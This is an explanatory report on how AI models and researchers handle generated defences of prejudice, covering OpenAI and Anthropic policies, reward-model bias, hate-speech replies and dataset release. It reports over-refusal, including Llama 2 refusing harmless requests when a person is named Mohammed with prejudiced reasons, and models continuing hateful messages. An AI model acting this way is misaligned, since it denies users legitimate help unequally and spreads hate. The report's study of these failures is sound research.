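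Giving the best case for a belief, with replies, would suit a teacher who needs both sides for a classroom discussion. It is less suitable for a researcher who wants to know what believers think, because the model may produce a better argument than most believers would give. The husband can copy the first three sentences and stop before "But". The model could make this harder by putting each reply in the same sentence as the argument, as in "Small children need constant care, which is as good a reason for fathers to stay at home as for mothers." He would then have to edit the text instead of just cutting it. However, the argument would never appear at full strength, and the teacher may have wanted to show the class the full-strength version.

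A researcher could use the plain advocacy as a sample of rhetoric for testing replies, but it gives no information about why anyone holds the belief. The husband gets what he was looking for and can paste it unchanged, because it has no context to remove. A disclaimer at the top would hardly help, since he would leave it out.

### What developers require

In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI prohibits the worst content even when it comes with a disclaimer. For example, a model may not write a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State, even if it first states that it does not endorse the group.

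The rule on hateful content belongs to the highest level of the Spec, so neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch it off. It forbids slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race, religion, gender or disability. Models may still describe or quote hateful content for critical, analytical or educational purposes if they do not endorse or legitimise it. In one example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The model may quote an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s if it labels the quotation as propaganda and explains that it dehumanises people. Quoting it with only a note that the slogan was common at the time would break the rule.

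Under another rule, models should generally fulfil requests to present a view from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and users do not have to share the view or justify their interest in it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. Refusing counts as a mistake, and the approved answer opens with a reminder that his policies killed millions of people, then argues that parts of his leadership were effective.

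The homemaker claim falls between these two rules. It looks like an opinion because many people sincerely hold it and it contains no insult. But a critic could say that telling women what their lives are for demeans them. The description of believers and the best case with replies would be acceptable on either reading. The plain advocacy is doubtful, although a model would probably write it if the user asked for a persuasive essay. The defence LLaMA-2 wrote for Guo and colleagues, of a social media post that called women accessories, looks much more like legitimising hateful content.

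OpenAI does not allow models to produce new forbidden material, even for legitimate research, but lets them translate, summarise or classify hateful text that the user supplies. The reasoning is that the user already has the text, so the model adds little risk. A research team could therefore have a model sort a thousand real misogynistic posts by argument, but could not have it write new ones. Real posts are better evidence of what prejudiced people say, so this restriction limits research less than it might seem to.

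OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the Spec, including one in December 2025, mainly about teenage users, and one in August 2026 that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The August change could matter here because people often build a prejudice into a question. For example, "Why are women happier at home?" assumes that they are, and an answer that simply lists reasons leaves that assumption unchallenged.

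The Spec is also a goal rather than a description of what the models do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a north star and present tests of how well models follow it.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general models, though some specialised models do not fully fit it. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document, the company wants Claude to be a good and wise agent that can handle moral uncertainty, and gives it rules of thumb for weighing helpfulness against other values. Anthropic's more specific guidelines, on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity, should never conflict with the constitution.

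A model that relies on judgement could either accept or refuse a request to defend a prejudice. Rules about honesty don't decide the matter, because Anthropic makes an exception for what it calls performative assertions. These include playing devil's advocate, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude is therefore not lying if it writes the case for the homemaker claim on request, even if it would not defend the claim otherwise. This is reasonable between Claude and the person who asked, since both know that the text is a performance, but someone who later reads it on social media does not know that.

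### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers used to train models mainly to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. This works when a request is plainly harmful, but the researcher and the husband may use identical words. A model that decides from apparent intent then has to guess, and it will either refuse the researcher or help the husband. People can also lie about their intentions, as the husband would if he wrote that he was preparing a lecture on sexism.

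Alternatively, the developer can score the safety of the answer. During training, the model is rewarded for being as helpful as possible without producing forbidden content, whoever seems to be asking. In September 2025 OpenAI adopted a version of this approach, which it calls safe completion, as the refusal style in the Spec. OpenAI expected the change to make answers more helpful and transparent when requests are near the limits of what is allowed.

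The Spec contains examples of such answers. When a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the Islamic State, the model declines, then explains that these pamphlets create a story of "us" against "them" and promise belonging, lists warning signs of radicalisation, and suggests how families and teachers can respond. When a user asks for all the reasons to put Christians in camps, the model offers to discuss concerns about religion in public life or the history of religious persecution. A researcher would learn something from either answer, while a recruiter would get only a general account of how pamphlets work, which he probably knows already.

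Intent still matters if the user reveals it. OpenAI allows a model to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but not for someone who has just said they plan to build one. When the intent is unclear, the model should usually assume the best. It should never ask users about their purpose in order to decide whether to refuse, because the questions would burden honest users and liars would get past them.

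Safe completion is harder to apply to prejudice than to explosives. A model can explain in general how explosives work but leave out the quantities, which answers a curious student's question without giving a bomber what he needs. "Children need their mother at home" has no dangerous detail to remove, and a researcher studying this reason wants the same sentence as a husband who would use it as a justification. The model can only change how it presents the reason, for example by attributing it to believers or adding a reply. No one seems to have published a comparison of the two kinds of training on requests about prejudice, so it is unclear how much safe completion helps with them.

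### Explanations that leave out the stereotype

In much of today's training, a second program called a reward model scores each answer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. This scoring can go wrong. If the reward model gives a low score to any answer that mentions a stereotype, the language model will learn to explain prejudice without mentioning stereotypes.

In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) found signs of this problem. They used 30,899 social media posts, about half of them offensive, that people had already labelled with the group each post was about and the stereotype it implied. One post joked that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it. The joke depends on a stereotype about race and unemployment, so an explanation that doesn't mention the stereotype can hardly show why the joke is offensive.

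Four language models each wrote three explanations of every post. For the first, they saw only the post. For the second, they also saw whether people had found it offensive. For the third, they saw the group and the stereotype as well. Vecchi and colleagues then checked how often various scorers preferred the third explanation. HARM, in the last row, is their own reward model. The figures for people cover only offensive posts.

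| Scorer | Preferred it to the explanation written with the offensiveness label | Preferred it to the explanation written from the post alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 60% |
| ArmoRM, a general reward model | 28% | 49% |
| URM, a general reward model | 23% | 44% |
| Language models as judges | 11% | 18% |
| HARM | 79% | 87% |

The general reward models tended to give higher scores to explanations with less offensive language and a less negative tone. Sanitised explanations scored 37% higher on average. A model trained on these scores might learn to write only that a post "promotes harmful stereotypes".

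The human evidence is weaker than the size of the collection suggests. Crowdworkers compared explanations of only 200 posts, and the researchers discarded many of the ratings for poor quality. Six in ten is also a modest majority. The figures from language model judges are hard to interpret because those judges also seldom preferred the explanation written with the label to the one written from the post alone. Perhaps they often gave both explanations the same score, which would not count as a preference for either.

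Vecchi and colleagues designed HARM to correct the bias by changing how much weight a general reward model gives to qualities such as coherence. But they trained it on the assumption that, for offensive posts, the explanation with the stereotype is always better. It rates that explanation higher far more often than people do, so it may have replaced one bias with the opposite one. The large developers use their own reward models, which could behave differently from the two in the table.

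The usual tests of reward models may not reveal the problem. Vecchi and colleagues point out that the safety questions in a leading test, RewardBench, mainly check whether a reward model scores a refusal above a harmful answer. Its successor excludes debatable cases by design. A request for the reasons behind the homemaker claim is one such case, and a reward model could get an excellent safety score while penalising every useful answer to it.

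### Refusals that depend on a name

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. OpenAI counts this as a failure. For instance, a model breaks OpenAI's Model Spec if it declines to write a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and transgender people is harmful. A model would presumably decline because the request mentions a sensitive subject.

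Over-refusal can also affect some groups more than others. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 models, now long out of date, the beginnings of harmless sentences to complete. They based each sentence on a known stereotype, such as that women are just homemakers, but removed everything offensive and named no group. The only hint of a group was the person's first name or, in some cases, surname.

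The largest Llama 2 model suggested a fun art class when given a prompt in which John had just signed up the kids for something. When the parent was named Mohammed, it apologised and declined to suggest activities that might promote violence. Chehbouni and colleagues call this a harmful refusal, because the reason given for refusing expresses the prejudice that safety training should have removed. The table shows how the models responded to Muslim and white American names.

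| Model | Ordinary refusals, Muslim / white names | Harmful refusals, Muslim / white names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 22% / 2% | 9% / 0% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 27% / 4% | 2% / 0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 40% / 26% | 10% / 6% |

The older Llama 1, which had little safety training, never refused, but 6% of its completions were openly harmful. In Llama 2 such completions had almost disappeared. Meta had used an automatic toxicity detector to check its models. The researchers trained the same kind of detector and ran it on all the replies, and it found nothing toxic. The harmful refusals were polite and mentioned respect and inclusion, so the problem was visible only in comparison with what the model wrote about John.

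If a current model still did this, a student called Mohammed who asked why some people distrust Muslims might get a refusal, while a student called John would get an explanation. A researcher comparing the model's accounts of different prejudices could also mistake differences in how readily it discusses each group for differences between the prejudices. The study doesn't show that this happens now, but changing one name and comparing the replies would work just as well as a test of newer models.

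### Responses to hate speech

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that was too cautious with harmless sentences also lacked sufficient caution when responding to hateful messages. In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) gave it and six other models more than 26,000 hateful messages without any instructions. An automatic classifier flagged 68% of Llama 2's replies to one set of messages as hate speech, and 35% of its replies to a second set that contained more slurs and open insults.

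The difference between the two studies probably comes partly from the format. Chehbouni and colleagues told the model it was a helpful assistant and should fill in a blank. Piot and Parapar supplied only the message, which a model may continue in the same style instead of answering. A model's refusal rate in one format is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in another.

Llama 3 and Mistral also produced more hate in response to the set with fewer slurs. Piot and Parapar think open insults gave the models a clearer signal not to join in. This is worrying for claims like the homemaker one, which contain nothing a model would recognise as abuse. But Vicuna and Google's Gemini showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-4 seldom produced hate in response to either set (5% and 3%). Mistral's safe mode, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, more than halved its hateful replies to both sets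 but did not eliminate them.

Three people also labelled a sample of 1,600 replies by hand. The sample came from messages where the classifier had flagged at least one model's reply. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote counterspeech more than 70% of the time. Gemini blocked more than 80% of the exchanges and wrote counterspeech in about 10%. Both responses avoid adding to the hate, but Piot and Parapar consider counterspeech ideal.

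One message in the collection resembles the homemaker claim. It blames women's entry into the labour market for the downfall of Western civilisation and says they should be at home raising children. The model's reply called this view outdated and narrow-minded, and defended women's right to equal opportunities. Such a reply gives the writer no new justification, but it also does nothing to find out why he believes what he does. Nobody showed the replies to people who hold such views, so the study doesn't show whether being called narrow-minded would change anyone's mind. Newer models have since replaced all those it covers.

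### What a truth constraint leaves untouched

Requiring GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The same requirement should also remove some of the material that people use to support prejudice. A model that follows it can't invent a study in which the children of working mothers commit twice as many crimes, or cite a real study for something the study did not find.

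A model can justify prejudice without making a false statement of fact. For example, it could correctly say that women do most of the childcare, then add that so many families can hardly be wrong. But the figure is also compatible with women having had little choice.

OpenAI's Spec covers a similar case, in which a user asks for average scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, by ethnicity and by parents' education. Refusing would be a mistake, since the question is factual. The approved answer gives both sets of figures, along with a note that score differences depend on a mixture of factors, including income and access to good schools. For example, students whose parents did not finish high school averaged 903 points, and those whose parents had a high school diploma averaged 961. But someone who wants to argue that one ethnic group is less intelligent can still copy the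 ethnic averages and leave out the rest.

A stricter rule would require the model to include any context that would change how a reader understands the figure. OpenAI's honesty rule partly does this already, because it treats deliberately withholding such information as a kind of lie. But explicit instructions can override this default, so a user who asks for a one-sided case may well get one. People also disagree about which context is relevant. A feminist would want the childcare figure to include evidence about the cost of nurseries, while a traditionalist might want a survey in which mothers say they would prefer to work less.

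Neither rule applies to claims about duty and purity. The advocacy at the start of this section contains only one sentence that a fact-checker could usefully check, the one about how quickly an employer can replace a woman. The text would lose very little if the model removed that sentence, because the rest is about what matters most and what girls should want.

A developer could forbid models to make moral claims in their own voice. That would also prevent them from rebutting such claims, because "it is a duty for fathers too" is as much a moral claim as the one it answers. It would be better to require attribution, so that the model writes "many believers regard motherhood as sacred" and "critics answer that fathers have the same duty". Those are factual statements about what people think, so a requirement to be truthful can apply to them. But anyone can remove this safeguard by deleting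 the first few words of each statement.

### Should models present prejudice even-handedly?

OpenAI wants its models, by default, to give relevant context on moral questions without taking a side. It argues that forming opinions is a central part of human autonomy, and that a model can steer people by leaving out a viewpoint as well as by promoting one. On this view, refusing to discuss a polarising topic isn't neutral either, because it favours whatever most people already accept. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise says it aims to help users make their own best decisions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it appeals to human autonomy and intellectual freedom to defend the wider policy of having models follow instructions within set limits, even when some people dislike the result.

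A traditional Catholic who asks about the homemaker claim and gets a lecture will probably conclude that the model is biased, and may ignore it on other subjects. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people saw chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. A fair statement of her view could make her more willing to read the replies to it. It is also more accurate than a caricature, which matters to a researcher regardless of how believers react.

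The objection to fair treatment is that it gives a prejudice a standing it should not have. If a model sets out the case for and against women staying at home as it would for higher taxes, a reader may infer that women's freedom to choose is just as open to debate. A woman considering a return to work may be insulted to see her freedom treated as one side of a question. Duguid and Thomas-Hunt's experiments on stereotyping suggest that accurately stating how many people hold the view could also encourage it.

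OpenAI acknowledges that its principle is controversial, since a model may stay neutral on views that some people find morally wrong. It says the model should still state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery or genocide, are wrong. On other topics, the model should give each view space in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it.

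Giving each view space in proportion to its evidence and acceptance works well for factual disputes. A model can give flat-earth theories one sentence and geology the rest. Moral claims may have little evidence to weigh, so the split would depend on how widely each view is accepted, which varies from place to place. In a country where most people think mothers belong at home, a model following this rule could give that opinion most of the space.

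The limit for human rights is more useful because it separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether raising children is the best thing a woman can do with her life. People have long disagreed about this, and some women who believe it live by it happily. The second is whether a husband, an employer or the law may make a woman live by it. A model can describe the disagreement about the first question fairly and still state plainly that nobody may force a woman to stay at home. An answer that only describes the disagreement is incomplete, particularly if the user is a husband who wants his wife to give up her job.

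### What has been tested on people

Most of the evidence on these safeguards concerns the models' output, not its effect on readers. Costello and colleagues tested a truth constraint with human participants, but on conspiracy theories rather than prejudice. Wang and colleagues tested paired explanations for and against a tweet being hateful, but measured only how people judged the tweets. Crowdworkers in Vecchi and colleagues' study chose the explanation they thought more faithful to the post, which doesn't show whether it influenced them. Guo and Wolfe's tests measure whether OpenAI's models follow the company's rules, but a model could follow every rule and its readers could still become more prejudiced.

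Three safeguards remain proposals, at least for prejudice: attributing each reason to believers, putting the reply in the same sentence as the argument, and requiring context for true figures. In an experiment, people could read one of the four answers above and then write a short message explaining the homemaker claim to a friend. Researchers would count how many messages kept the attributions and the replies, and would measure a second group's views before and after it read the messages. If most of the first group left the replies out, pairing arguments with replies would protect only the person who asked the model.

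## Safeguards in research and data release

A model's safeguards can't limit how an answer is used once someone has saved it. Researchers who study generated defences of prejudice save thousands of answers and must decide who will read them and whether to publish them. Guo and colleagues collected about 17,000 and published them all online.

### Whether to generate defences, and how many

Many projects, such as the trials of chatbots to reduce prejudice, do not need model-generated defences of prejudice. A project needs them when it studies the models themselves, for example to test whether they produce the same arguments as people who hold the prejudice.

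The research question also determines how much text to generate. If a team wants to list the arguments a model gives for the homemaker claim, and an argument appears in one answer in twenty, the chance of missing it in *n* answers is 0.95ⁿ, or about 5% for 60 answers. Estimating how common each argument is requires more answers. With 100, the margin of error is at most ten percentage points. Guo and colleagues compared eight models on six kinds of post. Generating 100 defences for each combination of model and kind, or using every post where a kind had fewer than 100, would have produced about 4,500 defences.

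Researchers can also make the text less useful to people who want to justify prejudice. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), a dataset of replies to hateful misinformation, keeps its hateful statements explicit and stereotypical instead of imitating realistic hate. Such crude statements don't help someone who wants a respectable argument, but they also wouldn't have helped Guo and colleagues study implicit sexism.

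### A checklist for dual use

Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed people who work in natural language processing, which studies and builds programs that handle language. Of the respondents, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% did nothing to prevent misuse of their work. They mostly considered misuse while choosing a project or writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper.

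Only 48 of the 256 people who started the survey finished it, and most worked in Europe or North America. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish, so the field as a whole may pay even less attention to it. However, one participant wrote "Please don't ruin science" in the final comment box.

Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the malicious reuse of something developed without harmful intent. This covers a troll who pastes a generated defence of prejudice under a woman's post, but it leaves out rationalisation, which may be the more common use of such a defence. For example, a husband who uses the same text to justify what he already wanted does not fit the definition, because he thinks he is right.

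Their checklist has eight questions. The first five ask whether researchers have stated their product's intended use, and whether anyone could use it for surveillance or military purposes, or to oppress a group or manipulate people. The last three ask whether they used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them to think about misuse, and whether an ethics board reviewed the product for dual use.

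On the checklist by Kaffee and colleagues, the questions about oppression and manipulation would both be answered yes for a set of generated defences of prejudice, but also for a set of real sexist posts and for almost any language model. The checklist can help a team notice the problem, but not choose between ways of releasing the data. Kaffee and colleagues call it a starting point.

Guo and colleagues' ethics board approved the procedure for human evaluation, which is what such boards normally examine. Kaffee and colleagues point out that ethics boards seldom review the wider effects of research on society. Approval of a study therefore does not mean that anyone has weighed the risks of publishing its data.

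No revised version of the checklist seems to have appeared. Papers on later datasets discuss dual use by name, but usually in a free-form paragraph rather than by answering the checklist's eight questions.

### Protecting the people who read the texts

In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) set out a routine for teams that work with harmful text. Before starting, the team discusses the aims and the likely risks. During the work, members check in with one another regularly, limit how much each person reads and have access to psychological support. Afterwards they talk about what went wrong. Programmers can test their code on dummy text so that they see much less of the real material.

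*STEMTOX* (2025), a study of toxic memes, limited the people labeling its data (annotators) to 50 items a day and gave them a daily 15-minute well-being session. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends similar protection and a clear way for annotators to opt out.

Kirk and colleagues admit that they could not speak for poorly paid annotators. Later research has looked at crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for people they never meet. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks, 17 of whom had worked with hate speech, and found no shared standard for warning workers. One designer assumed that anyone who uses the internet is already used to such content. Another let workers leave at any time, but those who left lost their pay. A third had stopped collecting feedback because workers might exaggerate their complaints.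 *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) follows up with work on designing better risk disclosures.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2024) found that warnings had no effect on how people felt when they saw negative material, and increased their distress beforehand. A warning can still let workers turn a task down, as long as they are not penalized for doing so.

Annotators may also come to believe what they read. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, had 199 moderators rate 16 COVID-19 headlines for interest, then judge the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment, some moderators judged accuracy the first time they saw the headlines, and for them repetition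 no longer made false headlines more believable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports that a general warning that some statements may be false made no clear difference to the effect of repetition, whereas cues about particular statements did.

Guo and colleagues' raters rated how helpful each defence was, which is closer to rating how interesting a headline is than to judging whether it is true. Asking raters whether each argument is sound would take little effort and might protect them. It might not work as well for "motherhood is sacred", which nobody can check the way they can check a headline.

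For the published paper, Kirk and colleagues also recommend a content warning at least a page before the first example, placeholders for slurs, and a correction beside each false claim. Authors may need protection too. After one paper on online misogyny, people abused the researchers online, published their personal details and complained to their funders. Kirk and colleagues suggest that authors tell their employers before publication and remove their private information from the web.

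HARMCHECK, their checklist, has researchers record the steps they took. Like Kaffee and colleagues' list, it does not seem to have a revised version. It deals with how to present harmful text in a paper, where a watermark can make clear that the authors disagree with an example, but a row in a downloaded file has no watermark.

### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. A collection full of harmful text can still have a low marginal risk, because people who want such text can easily get it elsewhere.

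This is a strong argument for releasing generated defences. Sexist arguments are common online, and a capable model can write more of them in seconds. Anyone can now get better ones from the program described in *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026), which has public code and argues for or against any proposition. It works out what the audience believes and values, decides where to use logic or emotion, searches the web for evidence and revises its draft. GPT-5.4 usually rated the results above those of a single direct request. These ratings do not show how people would react, but someone who wants a polished argument has little use for a one-sentence defence by GPT-3.5.

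On the other side, Guo and colleagues' raters found it hard to think of defences themselves. The posts are often just insults or complaints, and Guo and colleagues say the models "intensify" the sexist views by adding moral reasoning. A reader could take from the collection an appeal to equality that the writer of the post never made. Users of the collection also don't have to prompt a model or get round its refusals. Nobody can recall the file once people have downloaded it, whereas a developer can retrain a model that defends sexism too readily.

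The collection saves perhaps a minute for someone who wants a single argument. It saves more for someone who wants thousands, for instance to train a program that defends sexist posts automatically, although generating thousands is also easy. Human ratings would be harder to replace, because that would mean recruiting raters. If a file records how convincing people found each defence, anyone can sort it to find the most convincing ones.

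If anyone can generate defences, releasing them also has little benefit for other researchers, who can make their own. The exception is the exact text behind a published result. Developers retire old models, and without the original defences nobody could check what Guo and colleagues counted.

### How researchers have released similar data

Guo and colleagues linked to their defences on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They acknowledge that some are "bluntly sexist" and advise care, but their paper describes no application process or user agreement. The original posts were also free to use without restriction, under a public-domain dedication. Advice like this helps only careful users. Owners can restrict access to a Hugging Face dataset later, but that doesn't affect copies people already have.

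*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) also made its data public, but paired each biased statement with a corrected response. The response to "Women are too emotional to be good leaders" identifies the stereotype, explains why it is inaccurate and concludes that leadership depends on skills, experience and judgement. Raj and colleagues discourage people from using the dataset as an inventory of stereotypes. Anyone browsing it sees the responses alongside the prejudice, but could delete them all in a few seconds. The remaining stereotypes and invented incidents would be less useful for justifying a prejudice than Guo and colleagues' defences.

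Many datasets rely on a licence to prevent misuse. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) promises an open licence that forbids commercial use. The owners could then object if a company sold the data, but most people who defend a prejudice have no commercial purpose. *ArabDiscrim* (2026), a collection of Facebook posts about racism and discrimination, allows only non-commercial research and urges users to store the data securely. Damo and colleagues likewise planned to share their data and code for research only. These terms prohibit use by trolls, but they are hard to enforce because someone would have to notice the misuse, and a paragraph pasted into an online argument does not show where it came from.

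Some researchers require people to sign an agreement before downloading their data. *ALTO* (2026), a dataset on online gender-based violence, requires an agreement and bans using the data to train harmful models. But it also has a CC BY licence, which normally lets people share copies if they credit the source. Someone who receives a shared copy may never see the agreement.

*FBHM* (2026), a dataset of hateful memes, has the strictest terms. Only vetted researchers and people who work on platform safety can get it, and they must agree not to distribute it or use it maliciously. The stated reason is that its labels, which map kinds of rhetoric and their targets, could help someone evade moderation or write more specific hate speech. Vetting keeps out casual users and records who has the data, but it cannot prevent a leak and may exclude campaigners, journalists and researchers without a university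 post.

Restricting the data may achieve little if the prompts are public. In *HateMirage*, Kasu, Biradar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 describe the target, intent and likely effect of 4,530 hateful comments based on false claims. They published the prompts and code but require an agreement for the data. The agreement makes sense for the comments, because real people wrote them and nobody could recreate them from a prompt. If the restricted data were generated defences of prejudice, anyone could use the prompts to make similar ones.

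Generated text can also inherit the restrictions on its source. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) uses a language model to extend an existing stereotype dataset. The team will release the additions only if the original licensors agree, and on the same terms as the original dataset. This stops researchers from getting round a restriction by generating variations on restricted material.

Researchers can also publish an analysis without the material. *Harm or Humor* (2026) provides labels for some restricted images, but researchers must get the images from their original source. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) withholds the Reddit comments it analyses, and its researchers review each request for the labelled data. They published their codebook, which gives the instructions for sorting the comments, but warn that people could misuse it to craft deceptive narratives.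 They withhold the comments mainly to protect the privacy of people who told personal stories, a reason that does not apply to text from a model.

### A decision about 2,000 defences

A hypothetical team has 2,000 generated defences of sexist claims, 100 for each of 20 claims. Four coders have sorted them by main argument, such as "children do better with their mother at home", and volunteers have rated how convincing they are. If two coders read each defence and nobody reads more than 50 a day, the sorting takes at least 20 working days. If a model did the sorting and the coders checked 400 of the defences in the same way, they would need at least four days.

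To estimate the marginal risk of release, a colleague who has not seen the set spends an hour getting defences of the same claims from free chatbots. For each claim, ten new raters then compare one of these defences with one from the set, without knowing which is which. Suppose they find the set's defence more convincing in 104 of 200 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In a second round, the team uses its top-rated defence of each claim, and the raters prefer it in 140 of 200. In that case, a typical defence from the set adds almost nothing to what is already available, but anyone with the ratings could easily find the more convincing ones.

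The team can release everything, give access only to approved applicants, or publish the categories and how often each occurred.

| Research question | Full release | Gated access | Categories only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which arguments do models give most often? | Anyone | Anyone, if the counts are public | Anyone |
| Do believers give the same arguments equally often? | Anyone | Anyone, if the counts are public | Anyone with comparable data from believers |
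| Did the coders sort the defences correctly? | Anyone | Approved researchers | Nobody outside the team |
| Would other categories fit better? | Anyone | Approved researchers | Nobody outside the team |
| Do believers recognise the defences as their own view? | Anyone | Approved researchers | Only for summaries of the arguments |
| Which wording is most convincing? | Anyone | Approved researchers | Nobody outside the team |

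Full release makes it easiest to find mistakes, including for people outside universities. It also lets anyone sort the defences by how convincing they are, and the team could never undo the release. Leaving out the ratings would reduce this risk, but then nobody else could check the team's findings about what convinces people.

Gated access lets approved applicants use the data to study any question. The team would need someone to assess applications for years, because if the student who handles them graduates and nobody takes over, new applicants can't get access. A data archive could assess applications instead. It should judge applicants by their project and their plans for storing the data rather than by university affiliation.

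Publishing only the categories withholds the polished wording, but a category such as "children do better with their mother at home" is already an argument that anyone can use. Readers would also have to trust the coders, because nobody outside the team could tell if they had put religious arguments about children in that category.

The team should publish the categories, counts, codebook and prompts, but restrict access to the defences and ratings. Keeping the prompts secret would achieve nothing, since the colleague got equally convincing defences without them. Most readers need only the counts, and the few who need the texts can apply. The case for restricting access is not overwhelming, because the set as a whole adds so little, but public release can't be undone. The team should repeat the comparison after a year. If free chatbots then match even the top-rated defences, the restriction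 no longer protects anyone and the team should remove it.
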